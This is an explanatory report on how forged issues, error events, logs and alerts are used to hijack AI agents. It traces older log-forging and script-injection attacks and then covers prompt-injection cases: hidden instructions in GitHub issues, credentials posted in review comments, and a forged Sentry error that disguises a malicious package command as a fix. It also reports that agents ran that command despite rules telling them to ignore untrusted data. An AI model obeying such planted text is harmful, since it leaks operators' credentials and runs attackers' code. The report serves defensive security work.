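# Forged bug reports, tickets and alerts as attacks on AI agents

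## How AI agents come to act on reports from outside

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an issue tracker, and act without a person choosing each step. Software teams now let agents read bug reports, support tickets, error events, log lines and monitoring alerts about their systems. The agent works out what has gone wrong, then runs commands, changes code or reconfigures a server. Outsiders write much of the text in these reports, or cause a machine to write it. An outsider can therefore forge a report to try to steer an agent that has far more power over the system than they do.

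### Where the reports come from

An issue tracker is a list of faults and requests that a software project works through. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) that appeared on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 32,000 an hour. Companies also keep private trackers, where employees file tickets and a support desk may copy in customers' messages.

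Other reports come from machines. When a program fails, an error tracker receives an event, often straight from a visitor's browser, containing the error message and the place in the code where the failure happened. Running systems also record telemetry. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides telemetry into logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as the rate of requests) and traces (the path of one request through several services). Monitoring software stores this data and raises an alert when a rule matches, such as when too many requests for missing pages arrive within a few minutes.

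CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, is automation that builds, tests and releases software when something happens in its repository. On GitHub, each automation is a workflow, a file in the repository that names an event, such as a new issue, and the steps that follow it. GitHub carries out the steps on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. For years those steps were fixed commands. In workflows that include an agent, according to Microsoft (2026), the agent interprets natural language from the repository and decides which action comes next.

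### From event to action

On GitHub, triage agents label new issues and spot duplicates, while review agents comment on pull requests and sometimes approve them. CI agents run inside a workflow and have access to a shell, and coding agents write code changes to address issues. Outside GitHub, incident-response agents respond to alerts about running systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made one generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026).

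In all these jobs, an event starts the agent, and the agent reads, decides on a diagnosis, label or verdict, and acts. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, simplified from an issue labeller in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When someone opens an issue, a workflow copies its title and body into a prompt, right beside the maintainers' instruction to choose labels. The model returns a list of labels, and a second job applies them to the issue.

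An agent investigating an incident reads more than the alert that started it. In one test by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent received an alert about a site's availability. It listed the metrics, read three of them, fetched the web server's logs and then read the traces before naming a cause and a remedy. Most of the text that shaped the diagnosis came from these later searches, so a harmless-looking alert is little indication of what the agent will end up reading.

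Vendors have made it very easy to start agents automatically. AWS's agent begins work on an alarm from Amazon's own monitoring, a page from the on-call service PagerDuty, a ticket in ServiceNow or any other source the customer connects, according to an AWS architect quoted by InfoQ (2026). AWS's *What's new* adds that since 14 September 2026 customers can also start their own custom agents from a webhook, a message that one service sends to another when something happens. Sentry, a widely used error tracker, sells an agent that looks for the cause of an error and writes a fix. According to Sentry's *Autofix*, once a customer turns on automation, the agent starts by itself when an error has at least ten events, has occurred within the last 14 days and is reasonably fixable by a machine-learning estimate.

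### Tokens, connections and approvals

An agent needs credentials to act on a service. One kind is a token, a secret string that lets its holder do things such as publish a package or change a repository. Depending on the workflow, a runner may hold GitHub's own token for the repository, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys to third-party services. An agent on that runner works in the same environment.

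Agents also reach outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. An agent connected to a tracker through MCP fetches issues and comments when it needs them. Even when a developer starts the agent by asking a coding assistant to look through the open errors, the agent reads whatever strangers have put in the tracker.

The harm a bad diagnosis can do depends on whether the agent suggests actions or takes them. If it only suggests, it posts its finding and leaves the next step to a person. Most products let customers choose. Sentry's customers can stop the agent after it finds the cause, after it plans a fix, or after it drafts a pull request. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, has a Review mode, where an administrator approves each proposed action, and an Autonomous mode, where the agent acts and tells people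 afterwards.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and makes it the general default for a new agent, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, the rules that tell the agent how to handle incoming incidents. Even in Review mode, the agent can send e-mail, post to a chat channel or query outside data without approval, because only operations on Azure infrastructure require it. GitHub (2026) is stricter with its Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June 2026. The agent has read-only permissions by default, and separate checks examine its proposed changes before they are applied.

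A person can also approve the run before the agent reads anything. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on agents in CI/CD, points out that this stops every attack it considers if the maintainer refuses the run. But refusing also denies the contributor the automated review, and the agent is exposed again if the maintainer approves. Approval therefore only helps if the maintainer can tell a forged contribution from an honest one at a glance.

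### Who can write to each channel

An attacker-writable field is a part of a report whose content an outsider can choose. Some channels consist almost entirely of such fields, while others let an outsider choose only a few words in a machine-generated line.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What an outsider controls | What starts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | Title, body, comments | A new issue or comment starts a workflow |
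| Internal ticket | Employees; customers too, if the support desk forwards their messages | Nothing directly, or the text of the forwarded message | A new ticket, or an employee's request |
| Browser error event | Anyone who copies the project's key from the web page | Nearly the whole event, including the error message | Repeated events, or a developer's request |
| Server log | The server, which copies in parts of each visitor's request | Requested address, referring page, browser name, attempted user name | An alert rule on the log, or a schedule |
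| Metric alert | The monitoring software | No free text as a rule, but the measured number and its timing | A value that crosses a threshold |

GitHub's *Script injections* tells workflow authors to distrust many fields of issues and pull requests besides the title and body, including branch names, labels and e-mail addresses. The warning is about workflows that let such a field run as part of a script, not about AI agents.

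The browser channel is open by design, since a browser needs the project's key to report an error and any visitor can read that key. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* calls the key safe to publish because it only allows people to submit events, but also says that "any user can send events to your organization with any information they want". Sentry describes such abuse as rare and lets customers block addresses or replace the key. A false event mostly wastes a developer's time when only people read the feed, but an agent may change code in response to it.

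Server logs can contain text from outside even though the server writes them, because the errors they record often include something a visitor typed. When Pasquini and colleagues requested a page that did not exist, the web server logged the requested path and the referring page, both of which a visitor can choose freely. The same log line included the visitor's network address, which an attacker has much less freedom to choose.

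An outsider can often plant text and trigger the alert that starts the agent at the same time. Each request for a missing page adds a line to the log, and enough of these requests set off the alert. Pasquini and colleagues found that sending many malformed requests usually achieved both. Sentry's first two conditions also look easy to meet, because anyone with the key can send ten recent events; only the third, the fixability estimate, depends on Sentry's judgement. With a public issue, opening it is enough to start the agent. In all these cases the attacker chooses when the agent starts as well as what it reads, and can make the planted explanation fit the fault that the agent is investigating.

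### One stream for instructions and data

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares language models with databases. Attackers once typed database commands into web forms, and some databases ran them. Developers now have a complete remedy, the parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched report as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it.

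Developers mark the parts of that sequence with role labels that indicate whether a passage comes from, say, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only what the labels contribute. They then ran it on a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the labels attributed the whole conversation to the user. The model was identifying the passages by their style, which an attacker can control. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose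 from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

This weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in an agent's input and the agent obeys it as an instruction. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, and Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to orders planted in issues and pull requests. Training only makes a successful injection less likely, however, whereas parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave a gap, because an agent that diagnoses faults has to rely on what reports state. An attacker can exploit this with false evidence, a report that gives no orders but misstates a cause or a remedy.

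### How many projects use such agents

Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running its Claude agent inside a workflow. About 2,200 files referred to OpenAI's counterpart and 1,600 to Google's. A file that mentions one of these components does not necessarily run the agent.

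*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter sample of about 197,000 repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) and some activity in the past year. By early October 2026, 6,345 of them had at some point held a workflow that runs or configures a coding agent, and 4,598, or 2.3% of the sample, still had one in the latest snapshot. Among repositories under a year old, 7.9% had held such a workflow, compared with 2.6% of older ones. An estimated 44% of adopting repositories drop their agent workflows within a year.

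Much higher figures circulate, but they measure the use of coding agents more broadly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. That estimate is based on traces in commits and pull requests, so it includes developers who use an agent at their own desk. This broader use rose steeply in the projects followed by *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), where the share of commits attributable to AI, excluding conventional bots, went from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026.

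The workflow counts matter more for forged reports, because an outside event can start an agent in a workflow. Ogenrwot and colleagues classed 38.4% of current agent workflows as review, 34.4% as triage and only 5.7% as writing code. Review and triage expose agents most directly to text written by strangers. By an automated and admittedly exploratory measure, 85% of the workflows that an issue or comment can start restrict who may trigger them. Workflow authors often have to add that restriction themselves. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI components for GitHub workflows and found that only 21 had an explicit setting for who may call the agent.

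All these counts cover public repositories. Incident-response agents mostly work inside companies' own cloud accounts, where outside researchers cannot search for them.

### A small web shop

In an invented example, a web shop with two developers keeps a public issue tracker where customers complain about broken pages. The shop's pages send browser errors to an error feed, using a key in the page source. Its server keeps a log, and an alert fires when the log shows more than 100 requests for missing pages in five minutes.

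One agent handles the shop's issue tracker, error feed and log, which it reads through MCP connections. It starts when someone files an issue, when an error has occurred ten times, or when the log alert fires. It has a shell on the machine that builds the shop's software and a deployment token that lets it release new versions to customers. The developers have set it to act without approval because most faults turn up at night and its early fixes were good.

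A stranger with no password to any of these systems can start the agent, which has access to the shell and the token, by opening an issue, by copying the key and sending ten errors, or by requesting 101 pages that do not exist.

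## Earlier attacks on automation that trusted outside text

Attackers used text to mislead automated systems long before those systems included language models. In most of the older attacks, one program copies an outsider's text, such as a user name or an issue title, into a place where another program interprets it. The first program treats the text as data, but the second applies a grammar to everything it receives, with fixed rules for what counts as a field, a command or the end of a line. If the outsider's text fits those rules, the second program treats it as if the program's owner had written it. Developers have fixed these faults in several different ways, only some of which can protect an agent.

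### Forged log lines and blocked addresses

Any server that accepts remote logins attracts constant password guessing. In the 2000s many administrators ran small tools that watched the login server's log and blocked addresses with too many failures. In *Log injection* (2007), Daniel Cid showed that a stranger could choose an address and make three of these tools, DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban, block it. Cid wrote a competing log-analysis tool, OSSEC, which he described as immune.

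Cid attacked DenyHosts without attempting to log in. When a visitor's opening message breaks the rules of the login protocol, the server logs an error that quotes the message and then gives the visitor's real address. Cid sent an opening message that imitated the log entry for a user who belongs to no permitted group, with someone else's address in it. DenyHosts searched for that entry's wording anywhere in a line, so it matched the quoted message and took the address there for the attacker's. By default, it banned the address after five repetitions. Instead of an address, Cid could also send a word that the ban list treats as covering everyone, which blocked all visitors from the server.

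The log accurately recorded the words the visitor had sent. The forged text misidentified the attacker but contained no instructions. DenyHosts responded according to its own rules, so this is an early case of false evidence.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software faults, lists log forging as entry 117. In its example, a web program logs a value that it could not read as a number. If a visitor submits a value containing a line break followed by the text of a complete log entry, the log shows two entries instead of one. Encoding the line break as visible characters prevents this, but it would not have helped DenyHosts, because Cid's forgery was a single line of ordinary words.

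Cid's one-character fix for DenyHosts made the search pattern accept the wording only at the very end of a line. A quoted message can never appear there, because the server always adds a closing quotation mark and the real address after it. The developers of fail2ban and BlockHosts patched their tools quickly. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, and the following February Borromini (2008) reported in *Denyhosts remote log injection vulnerability* that the Linux distribution Arch was still shipping the vulnerable version.

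Each of these patches closed one route and left others open. Both fail2ban and DenyHosts had already fixed forgeries in the user-name field in 2006, so Cid used the protocol complaint instead. A tighter pattern could also miss genuine failed logins, as joel (2007) found with a patched fail2ban in *Incorrect patch for fail2ban log injection vulnerability*. Danen (2013), in *CVE-2013-2178 fail2ban*, described a similar forgery flaw in how fail2ban handled web-server logs, where a crafted web address got someone else banned. That December, Grohne (2013) disclosed that DenyHosts could again be fooled through the user name, and knew of no response from its author.

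Ormandy (2007), answering Cid on the Full Disclosure mailing list, thought that better patterns would not solve the problem. He called the tools "fundamentally flawed" because they acted on text that unauthenticated strangers could write almost freely. He argued that administrators should ignore password guessing and enforce good passwords, and that anyone who insisted on blocking should read the system's structured record of failed logins instead of the text log. Cid replied the same day, agreeing that this was safer but saying that administrators could read logs from a central machine and could not do so with that record.

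Cid also pointed out that some network protocols let a sender fake the source address, so a tool that blocks addresses based on network traffic can ban an innocent party even when it parses every field correctly.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write their logs. It supported lookups, which are short expressions in a message that the library replaces with a value, such as a machine setting. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, in July 2013 the project accepted a contributor's patch that let lookups fetch data through JNDI. JNDI is Java's interface for finding objects by name, and it can reach other computers.

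An attacker could exploit a program that used Log4j by putting a lookup in any field that the program would log, such as the browser name. Log4j found the lookup in the message and contacted the server named in it, which belonged to the attacker. Log4j could then load and run code from that server without anyone reading the log or any alert firing.

An engineer at Alibaba reported the fault privately on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho of Cloudflare, records the first attempt to exploit it nine minutes later. Cloudflare sells filters that screen web traffic. Simple filters looked for the characters that open such a lookup, and at first they worked. Attackers then wrote expressions that Log4j would turn into those characters, so the characters never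 appeared together in the request. Cloudflare improved its filters but still told customers that they had to patch Log4j.

The lasting fix was to stop interpreting messages. Version 2.15.0, released on 10 December, no longer resolved lookups in messages by default, but the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* described the fix as incomplete in some unusual configurations. Three days later, version 2.16.0 removed message lookups altogether. The Apache Log4j developers also turned JNDI off by default because they considered it too risky to leave on. As Marinho warned, users who had stayed on an older version and turned on the recommended safety setting were still exposed, because other parts of the library could still resolve lookups. Two more releases addressed related faults by the end of the month.

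Removing the feature worked on every machine that received the new version, but many machines never received it. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, about 13% of them versions that still contained the fault. Sonatype can count these downloads because it runs the main download site for Java libraries, but it also sells tools for avoiding the faulty versions. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer, though it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

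### Titles and branch names in GitHub workflows

GitHub workflows can include shell scripts with placeholders for values such as an issue's title. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the real title before the shell reads the script, so the shell can't distinguish the title from the code the workflow's author wrote. If a title closes the surrounding quotation and continues with a command, the shell runs the command. Workflow authors can prevent this by storing the title in an environment variable, a named value kept outside the script, and referring to it by name in the script. The shell then parses the script before it substitutes the title.

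Shared components spread the fault to projects whose own scripts do not contain it. Khan (2024), in *CVE-2023-49291 and More*, described it in tj-actions/branch-names, a component that reports the name of a branch (a separate line of changes in a repository). Git restricts the characters allowed in branch names, but Khan constructed a valid name that contained a complete command. The maintainers fixed the component, but had to fix command injection in it again in version 9.0.0, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54416*.

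In December 2024 an attacker used a branch name to get a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads according to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. Nesbitt (2026) reconstructs the steps in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*. A workflow copied the branch name of each incoming pull request into a shell script and also ran the contributor's code. That gave the attacker enough access to alter GitHub's build cache, which stores files for later runs to reuse. The project's release workflow then restored the altered files and built the miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

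*Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the index where Python developers publish their packages, adds that these two versions came through the project's genuine release workflow. A check of where they were built would therefore have found nothing wrong. The attacker uploaded two more versions directly, using an old publishing token that nobody had revoked.

The Ultralytics maintainers had already patched the fault in August 2024. The advisory that Ecosyste.ms carries recommends using environment variables as the remedy, but a change made ten days after the advisory reintroduced the fault. *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, published by GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked secrets, identifies the attack code as a copy of a demonstration that Khan had published.

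In August 2025, attackers used a pull request's title to compromise Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. A workflow that checked titles copied them into a shell script, and it had a token that could write to the repository. The attackers used that token to reach the project's release workflow, stole its publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx.

Nesbitt's May 2026 scan of Python projects gives an idea of how common the fault still is. Of 152,000 repositories with workflows, about 21,000 had at least one suspect placeholder in a script. In 1,396 of them, an outsider could choose the inserted text. In 99 of those, an event such as a new issue or comment could start the workflow with the project's secrets available, and in ten, the same job held a publishing credential and a token with write access. These are upper limits, because the scanner checks only the workflow files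 and does not detect protections set elsewhere.

One project that Nesbitt scanned, elementary-data, was attacked in April 2026. A two-day-old account left a comment that broke out of a shell script, and ten minutes later a malicious version was on PyPI. The scanner, a free program called zizmor, had flagged the exploited line three weeks earlier.

### Privileges for a stranger's code

In some attacks, the outsider's text is already a program, so the attacker doesn't need to inject commands into a script. Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy (called a fork) and offer the changes as a pull request. Projects usually test such changes by running them. GitHub's ordinary trigger for this, pull_request, gives runs on a fork's code a read-only token and none of the project's secrets. A second trigger, pull_request_target, runs the workflow with the project's own privileges and secrets.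 That is safe if the workflow only does things like labeling the pull request, without running its code. The usual mistake is to fetch the contributor's version of the code and run its tests. The fork's build scripts and tests then run with access to the secrets.

Nesbitt traces a long chain of thefts to this mistake. In November 2024 a workflow in SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java code, ran a stranger's code under pull_request_target, and the attacker stole a maintainer's access token. Four months later that theft led to malicious code in tj-actions and reviewdog, two widely used sets of workflow components, and to the dumping of secrets from about 23,000 repositories.

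Escaping does not help here because the code is supposed to run. Projects can keep strangers' code away from secrets by using the ordinary trigger, or by keeping pull_request_target and never fetching the contributor's version. Many projects do not follow this advice. Nesbitt found about 7,000 Python repositories that use pull_request_target or a similar trigger in a risky way. GitHub's March 2026 plans included a setting that would let an organisation ban pull_request_target, but no firm date for it.

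Removing long-lived secrets does not fully replace this separation. Instead of a stored token, PyPI can accept a short-lived one that GitHub issues to the release workflow for each run. In May 2026, attackers who compromised the packages mistralai and guardrails-ai ran code from a fork, poisoned a cache as in the Ultralytics attack, and waited for the release workflow to restore it. Their code then ran inside the legitimate release job and took the short-lived token from memory.

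Coding agents have a new form of this fault. They read standing instructions from a configuration file that maintainers keep in the repository. Isbarov and colleagues put such a file in an unmerged pull request. The workflow fetched the proposed version of the code, and the agent loaded the file as instructions from its operator before it began to review the pull request. Like a hostile test file, the configuration file had authority because of where the workflow had put it.

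### Why escaping works for a fixed grammar

Quoting marks where a piece of data begins and ends. Escaping rewrites any character inside the data that the interpreter would otherwise read as the end mark or as part of a command. Suppose a program builds a script by inserting an outsider's text between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending. The escaping is correct if, whatever the outsider writes, the interpreter divides the script into the same commands and treats the original text as a single value.

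That condition covers an unlimited number of texts, including ones that no attacker has thought of yet. A developer can still guarantee it, because the interpreter follows a finite grammar exactly. In a standard Unix shell, for example, only another single quote can end a single-quoted string, so a rule that handles that character works for every text. Passing the text in an environment variable also works, because the shell divides the script into commands before it looks up the variable's value. Quotation marks around the variable's name stop the shell from splitting the value into separate arguments.

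The guarantee holds for only one interpreter at a time. CWE warns that if the sending and receiving programs assume different character encodings, the receiver may detect special characters that the sender did not, and that decoding the same text twice can restore special characters that an earlier check let through. The guarantee also depends on someone applying the rule everywhere a program copies outside text. It covers only the text's structure, so a correctly escaped error message can still contain false information.

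### What carries over to agents

Like the older attacks, an attack on an agent begins at a source, where text that a stranger controls enters, and does harm at a sink, an operation with privileges the stranger lacks. Security tools have long used taint tracking to connect the two. They mark outside text as tainted where it enters, follow it through every copy and assignment, and warn if it reaches a sink without passing a check. Wang and colleagues adapted this method to agent workflows by treating the agent's prompt as a sink and the agent's output as tainted. Of their tool's warnings, 95.6% were correct.

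The tracker can show that a stranger's text reaches the agent, but it cannot trace how the model processes that text. In an ordinary program, it can often establish that a value passed through an escaping function and is now safe. A model contains no such function, so it is safest to assume that anything the agent writes after reading a tainted report may be influenced by the stranger's text.

The older rule does little to protect the Codex issue labeller. Its second job receives the model's chosen labels through an environment variable, as advised for preventing script injection, so a label cannot run as a shell command. But a stranger who persuades the model to pick the wrong label still gets that label applied. Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between syntactic control of an interpreter and semantic influence over an agent.

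Language models have no counterpart to *e(s)* or to the parameterised query. A developer can encode any character in a report, but the report can still influence the agent unless its meaning is destroyed, and then the agent loses the information it needs. For example, a stranger could send the web shop an error message and blame the payment library in it. The message is well formed under any encoding, and the agent may treat it as true and remove the library.

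The older fixes therefore differ in how much they offer an agent.

| Older fix | Why it worked | Effect for an agent that reads reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor the search pattern, or read separate fields | The outsider's words cannot pass for another field | The agent can tell the real address from a claimed one, but still reads the outsider's words |
| Remove lookups from log messages | Logged text no longer runs | The nearest equivalent is to stop the agent reading free text |
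| Pass titles through environment variables | The shell never parses the title | Protects scripts that use the agent's output, not the agent itself |
| Run strangers' code without secrets | Hostile code finds nothing to steal | A misled agent has nothing to leak either, though its diagnosis can still be wrong |

### An old fault or a new one

DenyHosts is the best evidence that forged reports are an old problem. The forgery contained ordinary words and no command, and it succeeded because a tool with the power to block people acted on a stranger's false account of events. Ormandy objected to acting automatically on text that strangers can write, and the same objection applies to AI agents. Much of the damage also still comes from familiar methods. The Cline release compromise started with a prompt injection in an issue and then used a poisoned build cache, as the Ultralytics attack had. On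 this view, a language model is one more interpreter, with an unusually permissive grammar, and the usual limits on privileges should contain it.

One argument that AI agents change the problem is that a triage agent is useful only if reports influence what it does. Earlier automation didn't need this kind of influence. No honest visitor needs an issue title to run as shell code or a browser name to trigger a lookup, so developers could remove those behaviors and lose almost nothing. Whether a report should influence an agent depends on whether it is true and whether its author is entitled to request the action, and the text alone doesn't establish either. The possible harm is also broader. DenyHosts could only add entries to a ban list, but an agent with a shell can take any action its permissions allow, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which command would do the damage.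 Quoting can ensure that a shell doesn't run text as code, but training can't give the same certainty that an agent won't act on a forged report.

This second argument is right that the text cannot be escaped and that no patch will fully solve the problem. But the contrast with script injection is easy to overstate. Script injection has a complete fix and still occurs, because workflow authors have to apply the fix at every placeholder. Attackers compromised a release of elementary-data through a line that a free tool had already flagged. GitHub's default for pull requests from forks requires less work from workflow authors. It withholds secrets from strangers' code whatever the code contains, so attackers have had to look for projects that opted out. A similar default can protect an agent, because it does not depend on recognising a hostile report.

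## Instructions planted in reports

Prompt injection through a report happens when an outsider writes text in a report and an agent follows it as an instruction, although nobody with authority over the agent asked for that action. The operator, who sets the agent up, and the user, who gives it a task, have that authority. In the web shop, the two developers are both operators and users. The outsider doesn't need direct access to the agent or to know which agent will read the report. Trend Micro points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that without an agent, the same text would sit in a database row and do nothing.

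### Jailbreaks, script injection and false reports

A jailbreak also uses text to make a model misbehave, but the attacker is the user, who asks the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. In prompt injection, the user is the victim and usually never sees the request. The requested action can also be ordinary. The shop's agent installs packages every week, so training it to refuse dangerous requests gives it little reason to refuse a package that an attacker asks it to install.

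Script injection and prompt injection can start from the same issue title, and one workflow can be vulnerable to both. A rough way to tell them apart is to edit the title. If the attack still works after the title is translated into French, a model is responding to the title's meaning. If removing a quotation mark stops the attack, a shell is probably parsing the title.

An ordinary false report contains no instructions. If a report wrongly attributes a fault to a payment library and an agent responds by removing the library, the agent chose that remedy itself. An attacker can write such a report on purpose, as Pasquini and colleagues did with forged telemetry.

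### Issue titles and comments on GitHub

In December 2025 Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, described prompt injection in GitHub workflows under the name PromptPwnd. Aikido examined workflows that copied text from issues or pull requests into an agent's prompt and gave the same agent a token and tools that could change the repository. Its researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Google's Gemini CLI project by filing an issue containing instructions for the triage agent to write its credentials into the issue's public body.

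Google's workflow passed the title and body in environment variables, the standard protection against script injection. This kept the shell from running the text, but the agent still read it. Google changed the workflow within four days. Aikido reported the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders could generally start an agent that used Anthropic's or OpenAI's components only if a maintainer had chosen a setting that allowed it.

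The security researcher Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published a second set of attacks in April 2026. They called them Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct computers they have broken into. The attacks affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Against Anthropic's tool, the attacker put the instruction in a pull request's title, and the agent posted the stolen credentials in its own review comment. The attacker needed no server because GitHub carried both the instruction and the credentials. Anthropic rated the flaw critical. All three companies paid bounties, though GitHub initially treated the behaviour as a known issue.

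### Text that only the agent sees

In the attack on Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent. Guan put the instruction in hidden text, which the agent receives in the raw source but a maintainer reading the web page would not see.

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, which uses ordinary symbols to mark headings, lists and code, and GitHub displays this source as a formatted page. The source can also contain HTML comments, which are hidden on the page. A maintainer normally reads the formatted page, but an agent normally receives the source, either from the workflow or through GitHub's API, so it also reads comments that the maintainer does not see.

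A July 2026 case in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, depended on the same difference. The weakness can therefore arise in any service that formats text for people and passes the unformatted version to an agent.

Hidden text undermines human approval in particular. Suppose a customer files an issue with a web shop about a broken basket icon and adds a hidden comment telling the agent to print its deployment token. A developer reads two harmless sentences about the icon and lets the agent proceed. More careful reading would not have helped, because the page did not show the comment. It was visible in the issue's source, but few people check that for a complaint about an icon.

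Planted instructions can be invisible even to someone who reads the source text. *Agentjacking* (2026), a commentator's blog post, collects several related experiments. In one, researchers hid instructions for the coding assistants Cursor and Copilot in Unicode characters that an editor doesn't display. In another, by the security company Backslash, a tool that collects information about web pages passed a page's hidden text to Cursor, which then ran shell commands that sent the user's keys to a remote server.

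Many projects put HTML comments in their issue templates to tell reporters what to write under each heading. Reporters often leave these comments in, so a maintainer can't treat every hidden comment as an attack.

### A forged error in Sentry

Attackers don't need to hide an instruction when people rarely read the report before an agent does. Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed this with the error tracker Sentry. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 9 June 2026) calls the attack "agentjacking". The company's researchers Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran carried it out with one forged error and a key that any visitor to a website can copy.

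Sentry calls that key a Data Source Name, or DSN. It is the address to which the program sends its errors, made up of a server name, a public key and a project number. The format once had a secret part, which Sentry now describes as effectively deprecated. On its help page *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability*, Sentry answers no.

Older replies on Sentry's forum are just as relaxed. According to one in *DSN private/public*, the worst outcome is unwanted events. According to another, in *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, no automatic method can prevent such events, but customers complain far more about genuine crashes that nobody cares about.

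An attacker can find keys in a website's source, in public code on GitHub, or through Censys, a search engine for machines on the internet. The attacker then uses a key to send Sentry an event for an error that never happened. According to *Agentjacking*, the sender controls all of the event's contents, including the error message, the tags, the list of functions that were running and the names of the extra data fields. Sentry processes the event like any other.

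The disguise depends on Sentry's MCP server, the program that connects agents to the tracker, which returns an event as structured text with headings. Tenet's researchers put Markdown in the error message and in the names of data fields, which a reader would expect the website's own programmers to have chosen. In the server's reply, this Markdown produced headings, tables and code blocks that looked like Sentry's own. A command appeared under a heading that presented it as a resolution.

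This closely resembles log forging, where a visitor inserts a line break to make the text after it look like a new entry. In both cases, the outsider's text appears outside the field that should contain it. Agentjacking also makes the text seem to come from a more trustworthy source. An agent that would hesitate over a command from an unknown visitor sees what looks like advice from the company that runs the tracker.

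The planted instruction was to download a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and run it as a diagnostic tool. Developers routinely run such commands, and Sentry itself tells customers to start its MCP server with one.

The forged error has no effect until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, or makes a similar request. The agent then fetches the errors over MCP, finds the forged one and runs the command instead of looking for a fault in the code. The package runs on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The theft relies on the agent's access to a shell. The Sentry key gives the attacker no access to the machine, and the theft doesn't involve the token that connects the agent to Sentry.

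Tenet's test package checked whether the machine held credentials for cloud services, code repositories and private networks, and sent the results to Tenet in two messages. Tenet marked its tests as research and collected only limited data, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. A hostile package could have taken the cloud keys and GitHub tokens themselves.

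Tenet's researchers also told agents to ignore untrusted data, both in system prompts and in skills, which are sets of instructions for particular tasks. The agents still ran the package. The disguise makes this less surprising, because an agent can only follow such a rule if it recognises the text as untrusted, and this text imitated Sentry's. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage by its style.

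Tenet goes further and claims that firewalls and monitoring software on the developer's machine cannot catch the attack, because every action in the chain is authorised. This seems too strong. The developer authorised the agent to fix errors, but an unfamiliar package does at least two unusual things when it inspects credential files and then contacts an unknown server. A company that limits which servers its developers' machines can reach would have a fair chance of blocking the connection.

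In February 2026, the security company Snyk audited a skill that fetches Sentry errors for agents. According to skills.sh's *sentry* (2026), Snyk rated the skill a medium risk because events written by outsiders "could supply indirect instructions". Tenet later added evidence that agents follow such instructions.

### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet's post and the news reports about it give three main numbers: 2,388 exposed organisations, an 85% success rate, and more than 100 agents that acted on a forged error. All three come from Tenet, and they measure different things.

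Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a valid Sentry key that accepts events from strangers. It used passive reconnaissance, which means searching material that was already public, so the figure doesn't measure how many connect an agent to Sentry, or how many have an agent that runs commands without asking. Since Sentry intends browser keys to be public, a longer search would presumably have found more. Only 71 of the organisations, about 3%, are in the Tranco list of the million most popular websites.

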